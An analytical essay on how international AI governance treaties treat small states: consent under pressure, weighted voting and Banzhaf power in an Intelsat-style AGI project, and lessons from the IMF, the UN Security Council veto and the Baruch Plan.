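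If the founders pay for a new medical model and share it with countries that accept inspections, a state that refuses keeps everything it had. This is an offer whether the state's position is compared with what it expected or with what it had a right to. If the founders instead order their companies to stop existing sales until the state accepts inspections, the state is worse off than it expected to be. The founders might answer that it had no right to those sales. The International Court of Justice gave this view some support in 1986, when it held in Nicaragua's case against the United States that a state may end trade relations whenever it sees fit unless a treaty or some other legal duty prevents it.

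But when a country stops its own exports, the buyer is still free to look elsewhere, whereas a club may block other sellers too. Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell memory chips to the small state, the state wants to buy them, and Seoul would allow the sale, but the club forbids it. The other founders can't defend this by saying that they may do as they like with their own goods, because the chips are not theirs.

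They could defend it on grounds of safety. No state is entitled to expose others to serious danger, so a rule against reckless training only holds the small state to an obligation it already has. Requiring it to vote with the founders at the UN, or to rent its computing from their companies, would go beyond that obligation. The tests of good standing meet this standard fairly well, since they concern unapproved frontier training and attacks on members. However, the project could change the training threshold later, and a threshold low enough to cover ordinary medical research would be much harder to justify.

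A more troubling reward for good standing in Forethought's draft treaty is a commitment not to use AI to violate a country's sovereignty. Countries that lose their standing also lose this commitment. But states already have a duty to respect one another's sovereignty. The clause was probably meant to reassure outsiders, but it turns that duty into something the founders can bargain with.

Sometimes the side making the offer did not create the other side's need. Just Security's article about a minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine asks whether a deal is tainted when one state takes advantage of an unlawful situation that another created. Similarly, a country whose hospitals are under attack by someone else's AI agents might accept almost any terms for defensive tools. The supplier could exploit that country without having coerced it.

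### Standards that go beyond consent

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 2006 that the consent of states is not enough to give an international institution the right to rule. Many governments do not represent their people, and strong states can make refusal too damaging for weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane thought global democracy an unrealistic requirement, so they proposed a standard between that and state consent alone. An institution should avoid serious injustice, do more good than the feasible alternatives and live up to its stated aims. It should also be open enough for outsiders to criticise and contest its terms. They still wanted the continuing consent of democratic states.

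The imaginary licensing board might do well on some of these tests. If it has kept dangerous models out of circulation for ten years, it may have done more good than any alternative. But it would fail the openness test, because diplomats are afraid to complain about its founders.

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, gives agreement a larger role but sets conditions on it. His ideal is a fair and voluntary association of states. Their governments must represent their people reasonably well, be free from force and fraud when they agree, and bargain on fair terms, so that rich states can't use their wealth to dictate the result. The small state's agreement with the AI exporters would almost certainly fail the last condition.

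Christiano does, however, limit what states may refuse. Some aims, such as preventing a global environmental disaster, are morally mandatory, and a state needs a good reason to stay out of a reasonable effort to pursue them. Preventing a catastrophe caused by AI would surely qualify. If the small state rented its land and electricity to a reckless developer, it could not excuse itself by saying it had never signed a treaty. But the duty to help would not require it to accept the first arrangement on offer. It could reasonably reject a council of two great powers while agreeing to inspections by a body with wider membership.

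Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that Christiano asks for too much, because international institutions can have some legitimacy from the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* attributes a different view to the philosopher John Simmons, that an authority can be morally justified without being legitimate, and that only a legitimate one creates a duty to obey. On this view, the founders might be right to run inspections that prevent disasters, even though the small state has no general duty to obey them.

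Republicans such as Pettit have a different objection, which would apply even if the bargaining had been fair. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people cannot validly sell themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom does not require that anyone be "free not to be free". Suppose the small state's parliament had voted unanimously to join the board. Perhaps nobody wronged the state then, but the board could still cut off its hospitals today, and the state would have no more control over the board than if it had joined under protest.

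Any binding promise limits what a state can do later, and a treaty that does so is not slavery. But it matters a lot whether the state has agreed to a known rule or to someone else's discretion. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, every party may normally take part in negotiating an amendment, and an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. Treaties can replace these defaults, as two of the draft AI treaties do. The United States and China could amend the halt for everyone, and the founders' votes would be enough to amend the Intelsat plan. A small state that signed either treaty would be consenting in advance to rules that nobody has written yet.

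### Whose consent it is

A country is normally legally bound by the signature of its president or foreign minister. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception only for an obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. The International Law Commission kept this exception narrow because it did not want governments to have to investigate one another's constitutions. It had also noticed that most governments raising constitutional objections wanted to escape their treaties for other reasons.

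That makes treaties reliable, but it does little to show whether the people affected agreed. A president might accept foreign control of the country's data centres in exchange for surveillance tools, and the deal would bind later governments. In a debate on the Commission's draft, recorded by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states, Sierra Leone complained that some former colonies were still bound by one-sided "gin-bottle" agreements. The phrase recalls deals in which Europeans gave local rulers trivial gifts in exchange for land or trading rights.

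A dictator's signature does little to justify harsh terms for the country's people, but outsiders are still not entitled to impose those terms if the dictator refuses to sign. If only the consent of representative governments counted, the founders could dismiss an objection from any government they considered undemocratic, and its people would lose their only official voice. Where there is a working parliament, publishing the draft and requiring a vote would make the government's consent a better guide to what the public accepts.

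### What would make consent count

A state's agreement means more if it could refuse without serious loss. In the last row of the table, outsiders keep 9 of their 10 units, so the founders must offer more than 9 to attract anyone. A treaty could achieve this by letting non-members keep buying models for hospitals and schools. The founders would lose some of their power to make outsiders follow the safety rules, but they could limit that loss by still withholding the large chip clusters needed to train a dangerous system.

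Small governments also need time and expertise. In Forethought's preferred sequence, a few democracies form a coalition and strike a deal with the United States, and other countries are invited afterwards. This should be faster, but most of the world would see only a finished text. A small state's foreign ministry may have nobody who can tell whether a limit on AI training would apply to the health ministry's own projects. Since 2001 the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva has given developing countries subsidised legal advice on trade. The founders of an AI regime could pay for a similar centre, independent of them and staffed by engineers as well as lawyers.

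Consent can also go out of date, particularly when the technology changes every few months. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. Everyone who negotiates an AI treaty will foresee rapid change, so a small state probably could not rely on this article. A fixed expiry date would protect it better than a review conference, because the treaty would end unless the parties consented again, whereas a treaty under review continues if they fail to agree. Even an expiry date is not a guarantee, since the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty decided in 1995, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely.

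The original Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent. Its interim agreements of 1964 gave the American participant a majority of the votes. The permanent agreements that replaced them in 1973 limited any one participant to 40 per cent.

The last condition is that a state has the right to leave and can bear the consequences. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that does not mention withdrawal allows it only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Under Article 44, a state can normally withdraw only from the whole treaty. A small state that objected only to a new inspection rule might therefore have to give up its access to models and its incident warnings. The treaty could avoid this by allowing members to withdraw from some parts and keep others.

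Evidence from Africa is fairly reassuring for any founders who fear that easy withdrawal would make the regime unstable. Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, finds that several distinctive African practices on leaving treaties often serve to preserve the continuity of states' obligations. An AI treaty carries a special danger, because a state with enormous data centres could leave to race ahead. That is a reason to make withdrawal slow and difficult for frontier developers, but it hardly applies to a state that only wants to keep using a hospital model.

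### Whether this asks too much

Very few treaties would meet all these conditions. States often negotiate under economic pressure, political isolation or the threat of war, as Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026) observes in discussing whether a treaty imposed on Iran could be valid. If unequal pressure were enough to cancel an agreement, strong states could escape their promises too, and small states would lose treaties they rely on. A government might also refuse to make concessions to a weaker neighbour if a court could later undo the deal.

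This is a convincing reason to keep the legal test narrow, but the moral question is different. A treaty can be binding, and worth keeping, even if the weaker side's consent does not justify every inequality in it. The founders would then have to defend each unequal term on its merits. They might well manage this for strict limits on who may train frontier models, but would find it harder to explain why they alone should judge disputes.

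Unequal entry terms are sometimes acceptable. When Estonia joined the European Union in 2004, it had to accept almost all existing EU law, which it had no part in writing, and staying out would have put it at a disadvantage. About two-thirds of its voters had approved membership in a referendum the year before. As a member, Estonia could vote on new laws, appoint a judge to the EU's court and veto changes to the treaties, and since 2009 it has had an explicit right to leave. If an AI regime gave its members comparable rights, its founders could reasonably ask newcomers to accept a finished treaty.

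## Weighted voting and how much say it gives

A member state can have a vote and still be unable to affect the result. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes on its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, which was about thirty times what its population would have justified. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed twelve of the seventeen votes. Luxembourg's vote could decide the result only if the other members cast exactly eleven votes in favour. They all had even numbers of votes, so they could never total eleven, and Luxembourg had no power over these proposals.

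### Counting swings

The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way of measuring how much say each member has in 1965. It starts with a list of every combination of members that could pass a proposal. A member has a swing in one of these combinations if the proposal would fail without its vote. A member's Banzhaf index is its number of swings divided by the total for all members. Luxembourg had no swings, so its index was zero.

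In the plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", most decisions need a simple majority. The United States has 52% of the equity and the same share of the votes, so it decides these votes alone, and the other members cannot change the result.

How much say a state has in major decisions depends on which shares carry votes. Shares that companies or individuals buy from the 23% for sale carry no votes. The draft treaty is unclear about whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing, many of which would not be members, carries votes.

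Suppose the reserve carries votes but the 23% does not, either because companies hold it or because nobody has bought it yet. The United States then has 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and meets the two-thirds requirement alone. The proposal also requires the consent of six of the nine founders, so a major decision needs the United States and at least five of its eight partners. There are 56 ways to choose five partners, 28 to choose six, eight to choose seven and one to choose all eight, which makes 93 winning combinations. The United States has a swing in all of them. Each partner has a swing in only 35, those in which exactly four of the other seven partners agree.

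The swings total 93 + (8 × 35) = 373. The United States therefore has 25% of the power (93/373), each of the eight partners has 9% (35/373), and every other state has none.

That 25% understates the power of the United States. The sociologist James Coleman suggested in 1971 that the power to stop a decision should be measured separately, as the share of winning combinations that would fail without the member. On this measure the United States scores 100%, and each partner scores 35/93, or 38%. Both measures also treat every combination as equally likely, although Australia and Britain would probably vote with Washington more than half the time.

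Because the draft treaty does not require the founders' consent, the United States could at first make every major decision alone, including amendments. Other states would need to buy only slightly more than one percentage point of the 23% to bring the American share of votes below two-thirds, but the United States could refuse membership to a country that wanted to buy shares. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought says it wants meaningful constraints on US power over the most important decisions. A sentence requiring a two-thirds majority of all equity, sold or unsold, would fix it.

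The table compares these cases with one in which a single state buys the whole 23%. It assumes that the eight partners hold equal shares and that the countries in the reserve vote together.

| Rule for major decisions | Who holds the 23% | United States | Each other founder | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes and of founders | Nobody who can vote | 25% | 9% | None |
| Two-thirds of votes only | Nobody who can vote | 100% | None | None |
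| Two-thirds of votes and of founders | One state | 21% | 8% | Buyer 7%, reserve 7% |
| Two-thirds of votes only | One state | 52% | Under 2% | Buyer 21%, reserve 15% |

In the third row, a state that bought 23% of the project would have slightly less power than a founder holding under 2%. Requiring the founders' consent protects New Zealand from the United States, but it also protects New Zealand's influence from later members. If the reserve turned out to carry no votes, the buyer's power would fall to zero, because the United States and any five partners would already have two-thirds of the votes.

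Even if other states bought every available share and the reserve voted with them, together they would have 33% of the votes and would still need a founder's vote to block a decision.

The hypothetical state of three million people could expect little say under this arrangement. Its equal share of the reserve (5% split among about 180 countries) would be less than 0.03%. A board seat would require an investment of more than 1%, which in a trillion-dollar project is over $10 billion, or more than $3,000 per citizen.

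### The International Monetary Fund

The equal part of that reserve is very similar to the basic votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis. Every member gets the same number of basic votes, and under a 2008 reform these make up 5.502% of the total, according to the IMF. The rest depend on members' quotas, the contributions that each must make, with one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account).

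Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, reports that Ethiopia has 4,459 IMF votes. Its quota accounts for 3,007 of them, so the other 1,452 are basic votes. These basic votes raise Ethiopia's share from 0.06% of quotas to 0.09% of votes. The Marshall Islands have about 0.001% of quotas, but their basic votes are worth almost 0.03% of the total.

The United States has 16.49% of the votes in the IMF, the most of any member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Most everyday decisions, such as approving a loan, need half the votes. Major ones need 85%, so the United States is the only country that can block them alone. It has let its share fall over the years to make room for new members, but has been careful to keep this veto. When its share of the World Bank shrank in the late 1980s, members raised the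 threshold for changing the Bank's charter from 80% to 85%.

In December 2023 the IMF's members approved a 50% increase in everyone's quota to raise more money. Many countries had also wanted to redistribute votes, but the increase left voting shares unchanged, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States has about 17.4% of the quotas, so without its consent the increase would have fallen short even if every other member had consented.

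The US Congress had still not authorised the American part of the quota increase by the end of 2025. In May 2026 the Fund's board postponed the deadline again, this time to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). A month before that deadline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was still seeking congressional approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). One country's legislature had delayed the increase for almost three years, even though the change took no votes from any member.

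Changes that take votes from some members are even slower. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but it has only 6.4% of IMF quotas. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that many observers see China's dissatisfaction with its votes as one reason it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Major decisions at that bank need 75% of the votes and China has 26.4%, so it gave itself the same kind of veto that the United States has at the IMF. A small state dissatisfied with its votes had no comparable way to protest.

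Researchers at Boston University propose increasing the basic votes. A hundred small members now get only about 2.9% of all votes from their basic votes. For that share to reach the 15% needed to block a major decision, basic votes would have to rise from 5.5% to about 29% of the total, or slightly less if the members' quotas are counted. But the American share would fall below 15% once basic votes passed about 14%, and the United States can veto the amendment needed to increase them.

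In principle, small members can block amendments too. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) records that a reform of the Fund's executive board needed both 85% of the votes and three-fifths of the members. Any 77 members, even the smallest, could therefore have blocked it by refusing, but they could not have forced through a reform of their own.

Small states have much less protection on everyday lending. The five largest contributors each appoint their own director to the executive board. Most other members share a director with a group of countries, and that director casts all the group's votes together, so a small state's votes may go to a position it opposes. Formal votes are rare, but members negotiating towards consensus know roughly who would win one.

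The *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, which the IMF (2026) published in April, promise to avoid large changes in any single review and to protect the quota shares of the poorest members, but protecting a very small share does not make it much larger.

### Counting states as well as money

The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects mostly in developing countries, uses a double majority. If its council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have given 60% of the money. Any 75 of the 186 participants can therefore block a decision, however little they have given. Donors can also block one, but no single donor has given the 40% needed to do so alone.

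The fund created under the Montreal Protocol gives developing countries seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee, and the richer countries that provide the money hold the other seven. If consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the committee and a majority in each group. Four developing countries can therefore stop the donors from imposing conditions, but the donors can also block increases in spending.

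The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, divides its 36-member council into chambers. Four seats go to large consumers of the minerals found there, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining and four to major exporters of the same minerals. The developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth chamber. Important decisions need two-thirds of the council, and a majority of any chamber can block them. Three investors can therefore block a decision, while the developing countries need more than half of a much larger group to do so.

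An AI agency could easily copy this by giving separate chambers to states that build frontier models, states that make chips, large buyers and everyone else. The small state's vote would matter most when the fourth chamber was closely divided. It could not block a proposal to cut off its hospitals by itself, but the proposal would fail if most states in its chamber opposed it.

Each extra majority required also makes it harder to act quickly against a dangerous training run, so the agency could let a simple majority issue an emergency order and require the double majority to extend it.

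### How the original Intelsat opened up

Founders who insist on a large share of the votes often promise to give some of it up later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes one such case.

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a global satellite system alone but chose a joint one, partly to win support in developing countries. Within weeks, however, it decided to keep those countries and the United Nations out of the negotiations. American officials wanted weighted votes and expected developing countries to insist on equal ones.

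The interim agreements of 1964 based votes on expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls counted too, which helped the United States because of places such as Hawaii. The United States began with about 60% of the votes. New members could receive no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

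The allies did get some protection. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. But if the members hadn't agreed after sixty days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% for matters such as budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead without Europe if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it. In practice the members settled most questions unanimously.

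Negotiations on permanent agreements for Intelsat began in 1969, and Japan and Australia drafted the compromise that became the basis for the agreements. When the agreements took effect in 1973, they capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. The American company that had managed Intelsat began handing over its work. Each country had one vote in a new assembly, but a board with weighted votes still ran the satellites.

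The new amendment rule also let smaller members initiate changes to the treaty. An amendment could pass with two-thirds of the states if they also held two-thirds of the investment, or with 85% of the states regardless of investment. A large enough majority of countries could therefore change the treaty over the main investor's objections. Nothing in the AGI plan would allow this.

Intelsat is evidence that an organization with lopsided voting power can become more open, but its founders had planned for this in 1964. The interim agreement required the United States to convene new talks. It also required the permanent arrangements to be open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union and to give every party a part in setting policy. The draft treaty for AGI sets a deadline for permanent arrangements but does not require them to have open membership or to give every party a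 part in setting policy.

The other members' bargaining position also improved over time. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the European governments could accept poor terms in 1964 and wait for better ones. The United States also needed other countries to host or build ground stations, and to agree on radio frequencies in a body where each country had one vote. A lead in AI might instead grow, particularly if AI systems speed up AI research. Forethought accepts that this would make the United States less willing to give up votes later. But the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, because the Netherlands and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that it cannot yet replace.

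Intelsat's rules required uniform prices, which kept service cheap in poorer countries. Its members privatised it in 2001, after competition had made it less useful to rich countries. So having more votes on the board did not protect small states when the largest members lost interest.

### Other ways to weight votes

Votes could be weighted by population instead of money. Roughly half of UN members have fewer than ten million people each, and together they have only about 4% of the world's population. Even voting together, they could not pass or block anything without other states, while India and China together could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

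Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, suggested a compromise in 1946. He noticed that a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote in a national election falls with the square root of the number of voters. In a country with a hundred times as many people, each citizen has about a tenth of the chance. The larger country would therefore need ten times the power in an international body, not a hundred times, to give its citizens the same indirect influence as those of the smaller country. Poland campaigned for square-root weights in the European Union in 2007, but the other governments did not adopt them.

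The table gives approximate shares of the votes in a world body under each rule.

| Rule | A state of 3 million | All states under 10 million | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Square root of population | 0.2% | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| Population | 0.04% | 4% | 18% | 4% |

Square-root weights would give the small state about five times as many votes as population weights would. But the hundred or so smallest states would still have only 18% of the votes between them, so they would need larger allies to block a two-thirds decision. The United States would be very unlikely to accept its 2% share under this system.

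The European Union instead requires 55% of its members, representing 65% of its people, to pass most laws. This protects small members well, because the thirteen smallest of the 27 can together block a law despite having less than a tenth of the population. But they cannot pass one without several of the largest countries, and they cannot propose one, since the Commission holds almost all of that power.

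Reserved seats have a similar limit, because their value depends on the voting threshold. If small states held four of twenty seats on a board that decides by simple majority, they would hear the discussion and could try to persuade the others, but they could not block a decision on their own. With seven seats, they could block any decision that required a two-thirds majority.

Most of these proposals therefore help small states block decisions, but few help them start any. Blocking can prevent a new cut-off, but it can't help a state that has already lost its models, because restoring access requires the body to act. One solution is to make every cut-off expire after, say, sixty days unless a double majority renews it. States that want to restore access would then only have to block the renewal. A treaty could also let any twenty members force a vote, so the founders could not keep a complaint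 off the agenda.

### What one state, one vote gets wrong

Defenders of weighted voting can point out that giving each state one vote gives people a very unequal say. Tuvalu has about ten thousand people and India more than 1.4 billion, yet each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Countries that together have less than a tenth of the world's population could in theory form a two-thirds majority there. If such a majority banned a kind of AI that Indian hospitals relied on, Indians could reasonably complain that others controlled their lives without giving them a fair share in the decision. Pettit's idea of shared control is ultimately about people, so republicans should take this complaint seriously.

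But it does not support allocating votes by money. Under the AGI plan, the United States would have at least 52% of the votes with about 4% of the world's people, while India's share of the reserve would be less than 1%. Someone who thinks Tuvalu's vote is unfair to Indians should object far more strongly to this arrangement and prefer weights based on population, perhaps combined with a requirement for a majority of states.

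A practical objection is also that powerful states, which an AI agreement needs, may stay out of a body in which they can easily be outvoted. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) says the Seabed Authority failed to attract the United States because it did not adopt weighted voting. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining in international waters under American law, without going through the Authority.

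The Seabed Authority is weaker evidence than this suggests. The Reagan administration rejected the original 1982 treaty partly because of how the Authority would make decisions. But the Clinton administration signed the 1994 revision, which introduced the chambers and guaranteed the United States a council seat, so one American administration accepted chambers without weighted votes. The Senate has never approved the treaty, though senators have also had other objections, including to royalties and limits on sovereignty.

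Powerful states have joined many bodies that don't weight votes. In the decades after the Second World War, only about a fifth of international organisations used weighted voting, according to the same overview, mainly lenders and groups that managed trade in commodities. But powerful states have tended to accept equal votes where decisions did not bind them or where they could block them. They limited the General Assembly to making recommendations and insisted on vetoes in the Security Council. An AI body that could stop an American company from training a model would require a much larger concession from the United States.

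The United States has sometimes accepted a small weighted vote. In ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, it has 9.1% of the votes and the European Union has 45.6%, in line with their contributions. Members must agree unanimously on the budget, new members and amendments. ITER cannot cut off anyone's electricity, so losing a vote there is much less serious than it would be in an AI body.

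The best argument for votes by contribution is that investors should decide how to spend the money they have put at risk. This is convincing for choosing contractors or deciding when to build the next data centre. It is much less convincing for deciding whether a country that owns 0.03% of the project may keep using the project's models, because a wrong decision would mainly harm that country's patients. A treaty could use votes by contribution for the first kind of decision and require a double majority of states and population for the second.

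## Vetoes and what they protect

Under the voting rules that serve smaller states best, a group of them can block a decision that would harm them. A veto lets a single state do this. Five members of the UN Security Council have had vetoes since 1945, and the US-China council that Scher and colleagues propose for AI would give one to both members. Whether such vetoes also protect states without one depends on what they can block.

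### How the Security Council votes

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, each member has one vote. A procedural decision, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, needs nine votes, and no member can veto it. Any other decision also needs nine votes, but it fails if a permanent member votes against it. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision.

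In September 2026 the UN Security Council voted on whether to keep a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, reports that eleven members voted in favour, two abstained, and Russia and China voted against. The proposal had more than the nine votes it needed, but the two vetoes defeated it.

If we ignore abstentions, a Security Council resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. On the Banzhaf index, each permanent member has about 16.7% of the voting power and each elected member about 1.7%. The ten elected members together have slightly less power than one permanent member. The vetoes also make it much harder to pass anything. If every member voted by tossing a coin, about 30% of proposals would get the nine votes needed, but fewer than 3% would also escape a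 veto.

Article 108 protects the vetoes themselves, because amending the Charter requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Some reforms can still pass. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. Only one of the five voted in favor, but all five had ratified the amendment by 1965. The change left every veto in place but gave elected members more influence. The permanent members now need four of the elected members' votes to pass a resolution, up from two.

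### What critics object to

The most common complaint about the veto is that it lets the five permanent members shield themselves and their allies. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts through 2025. Russia, including the Soviet Union, cast 155 of them and the United States 94. Russia vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In 1989 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a draft condemning the American invasion of Panama. The United States has used its veto most often on behalf of Israel, and Russia has vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria since 2011.

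Vetoes have also kept countries out of the UN. Security Council Report counts 37 Soviet vetoes of membership applications during the Cold War. Beijing used its first veto to block Bangladesh in 1972, and the United States vetoed Palestinian membership in April 2024. If the founders of an AI body could veto new members, they might keep a small state out because of its quarrel with a neighbour.

Critics also object that the list of permanent members reflects the outcome of the Second World War. Britain and France are on it, but India is not, and neither is any country in Africa or Latin America. The Charter still names the Soviet Union as a permanent member. A list of leading AI powers could go out of date much sooner, and if each power on it could veto amendments, the list would be just as hard to change.

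### The case for the veto

Defenders of the veto say that without it the great powers would stay out or leave. In 1945 many smaller states opposed the veto at the San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would have torn up the Charter to do it, and he then tore up his own copy.

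The history of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gives this argument some support. The United States never joined. In February 1933 the League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 for a report that rejected Japan's claims in Manchuria. As a party to the dispute, Japan could not block the report, so its delegates walked out and its government gave notice that it was leaving.

A related argument is that outvoted powers might fight. In October 2026 Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Anna Evstigneeva, said that limiting the veto would only move disagreements between the permanent members from the Council chamber to the battlefield, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. She also argued that a badly judged resolution can worsen a conflict, and gave Libya as an example.

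This argument is convincing for a decision to use force against a nuclear power, which would be extremely dangerous however the Council voted, but much less so for admitting Bangladesh to the UN or keeping a panel of experts. The veto may also have done less than nuclear weapons to prevent war between the permanent members, and it did not protect Ukraine from Russia, which is one of them.

### Attempts to limit it

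Since any of the five permanent members can stop an amendment, many reformers have instead tried to make vetoes politically harder to use. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give up vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and a group of smaller states wrote a code of conduct for the whole Council. By March 2026, 107 states had backed the proposal and 130 the code. Among the permanent members, only France supports the proposal, and only France and Britain support the code. They gave up little by doing so, because neither has cast a veto since 1989.

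Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, led a more successful attempt. The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency session. A state that casts a veto does not have to explain it, but Security Council Report found that every state that had cast one had chosen to speak. By the Assembly's annual veto debate in 2025, seventeen vetoes had led to seventeen meetings, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto*.

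These debates can't overturn a veto, though the Assembly can follow them with a recommendation. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) finds that neither of the two debates held in that session, which ended in September 2026, led to a recommendation. A similar rule would still help the hypothetical small state, because a founder that blocked its complaint would have to expect a public argument in front of every member.

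Countries have negotiated over changing the Council itself since 2009 without agreeing on even a text to negotiate from. In October 2026 India's ambassador, P. Harish, blamed a small group of countries, led by Italy and including Pakistan, for using demands for consensus as a "disguised, de facto veto" (IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026)). China wants more seats for developing countries but opposes text-based talks or deadlines until there is a clear consensus, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026).

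India wants any new permanent members to have vetoes too. That would be fairer to India, but each new seat would let one more government block action, and nearly all smaller states would still have no veto.

### Vetoes over action and over restraint

A veto over action stops a body from doing something to someone else, such as imposing sanctions or cutting off a supply, so it protects outsiders from the members acting together. A veto over restraint stops the body from limiting the holder's own conduct, so it protects the holder from everyone else. If Washington and Beijing must both agree before anyone can cut off a small state's hospitals, each country's veto protects the small state. If they must both agree before inspectors can enter an American laboratory, the American veto protects only the laboratory.

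One great power may hold both kinds of veto in the same AI body. The effect on a small state also depends on what happens if the members fail to agree.

| Decision | If there is no agreement | When one power's veto helps the small state | When it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising a training run | The run stays forbidden | It stops another country's reckless run | It stops the small state's own medical project |
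| Ordering a halt | The run continues | The order was aimed at the small state's harmless project | It protects a reckless run |
| Punishing a violator | There is no penalty | The small state is the accused | The small state is the victim |
| Lifting a penalty | The penalty stays | The penalty restrains a state that threatens it | The penalty has cut off its hospitals |

A great-power veto is most useful for safety when training runs need authorisation. If every large run needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing, neither can race ahead without the other's permission. If runs can instead go ahead unless the body orders a halt, each power can veto a halt to its own runs, and both can race. But a small state that wants to train a model does better under this second rule, because one hostile power cannot stop it. A treaty could give the small state the benefit of both rules by requiring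 permission only for runs far larger than a health ministry would need.

The Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq are an example of the last row of the table. They had no expiry date, so ending them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. In 1993 the lawyer David Caron called this a "reverse veto". If the sanctions had had an expiry date, a single veto of their renewal would have ended them.

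Expiry dates can also end something that a weaker party relies on. UN peacekeepers had monitored a ceasefire in Western Sahara since 1991, and their mandate came up for renewal on 30 October 2026. Morocco controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front wants independence for it. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States proposed replacing the mission and declaring autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only feasible solution. Eleven Security Council members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed the proposal, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). Russia then proposed extending the mission unchanged for a year but got only three votes, so the mission ended.

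Russia's veto protected supporters of independence from a settlement that eleven governments were ready to endorse, but it also left them without the monitors. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the General Assembly could use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's work. The Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November. An AI treaty could avoid a similar loss by making cut-offs temporary but letting inspections and incident warnings continue until members vote to end them.

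A great-power veto helps a small state when the body wants to act against it, at least one veto holder objects, and the state keeps what it has if the body does nothing. It doesn't help a state that no veto holder wants to defend. In March 2011 Russia and China could have stopped the UN Security Council from authorising force in Libya, but both abstained. Many Libyans wanted the intervention, so the lack of a veto may have helped them. A government that depends on a patron's veto also has to keep the patron friendly, which on Pettit's view makes it subject to the patron.

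### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control and limiting the use of the veto. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the US government, presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines onwards, and license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. States that broke the rules would be certain to face punishment. Permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect a violator, but would keep it for other matters.

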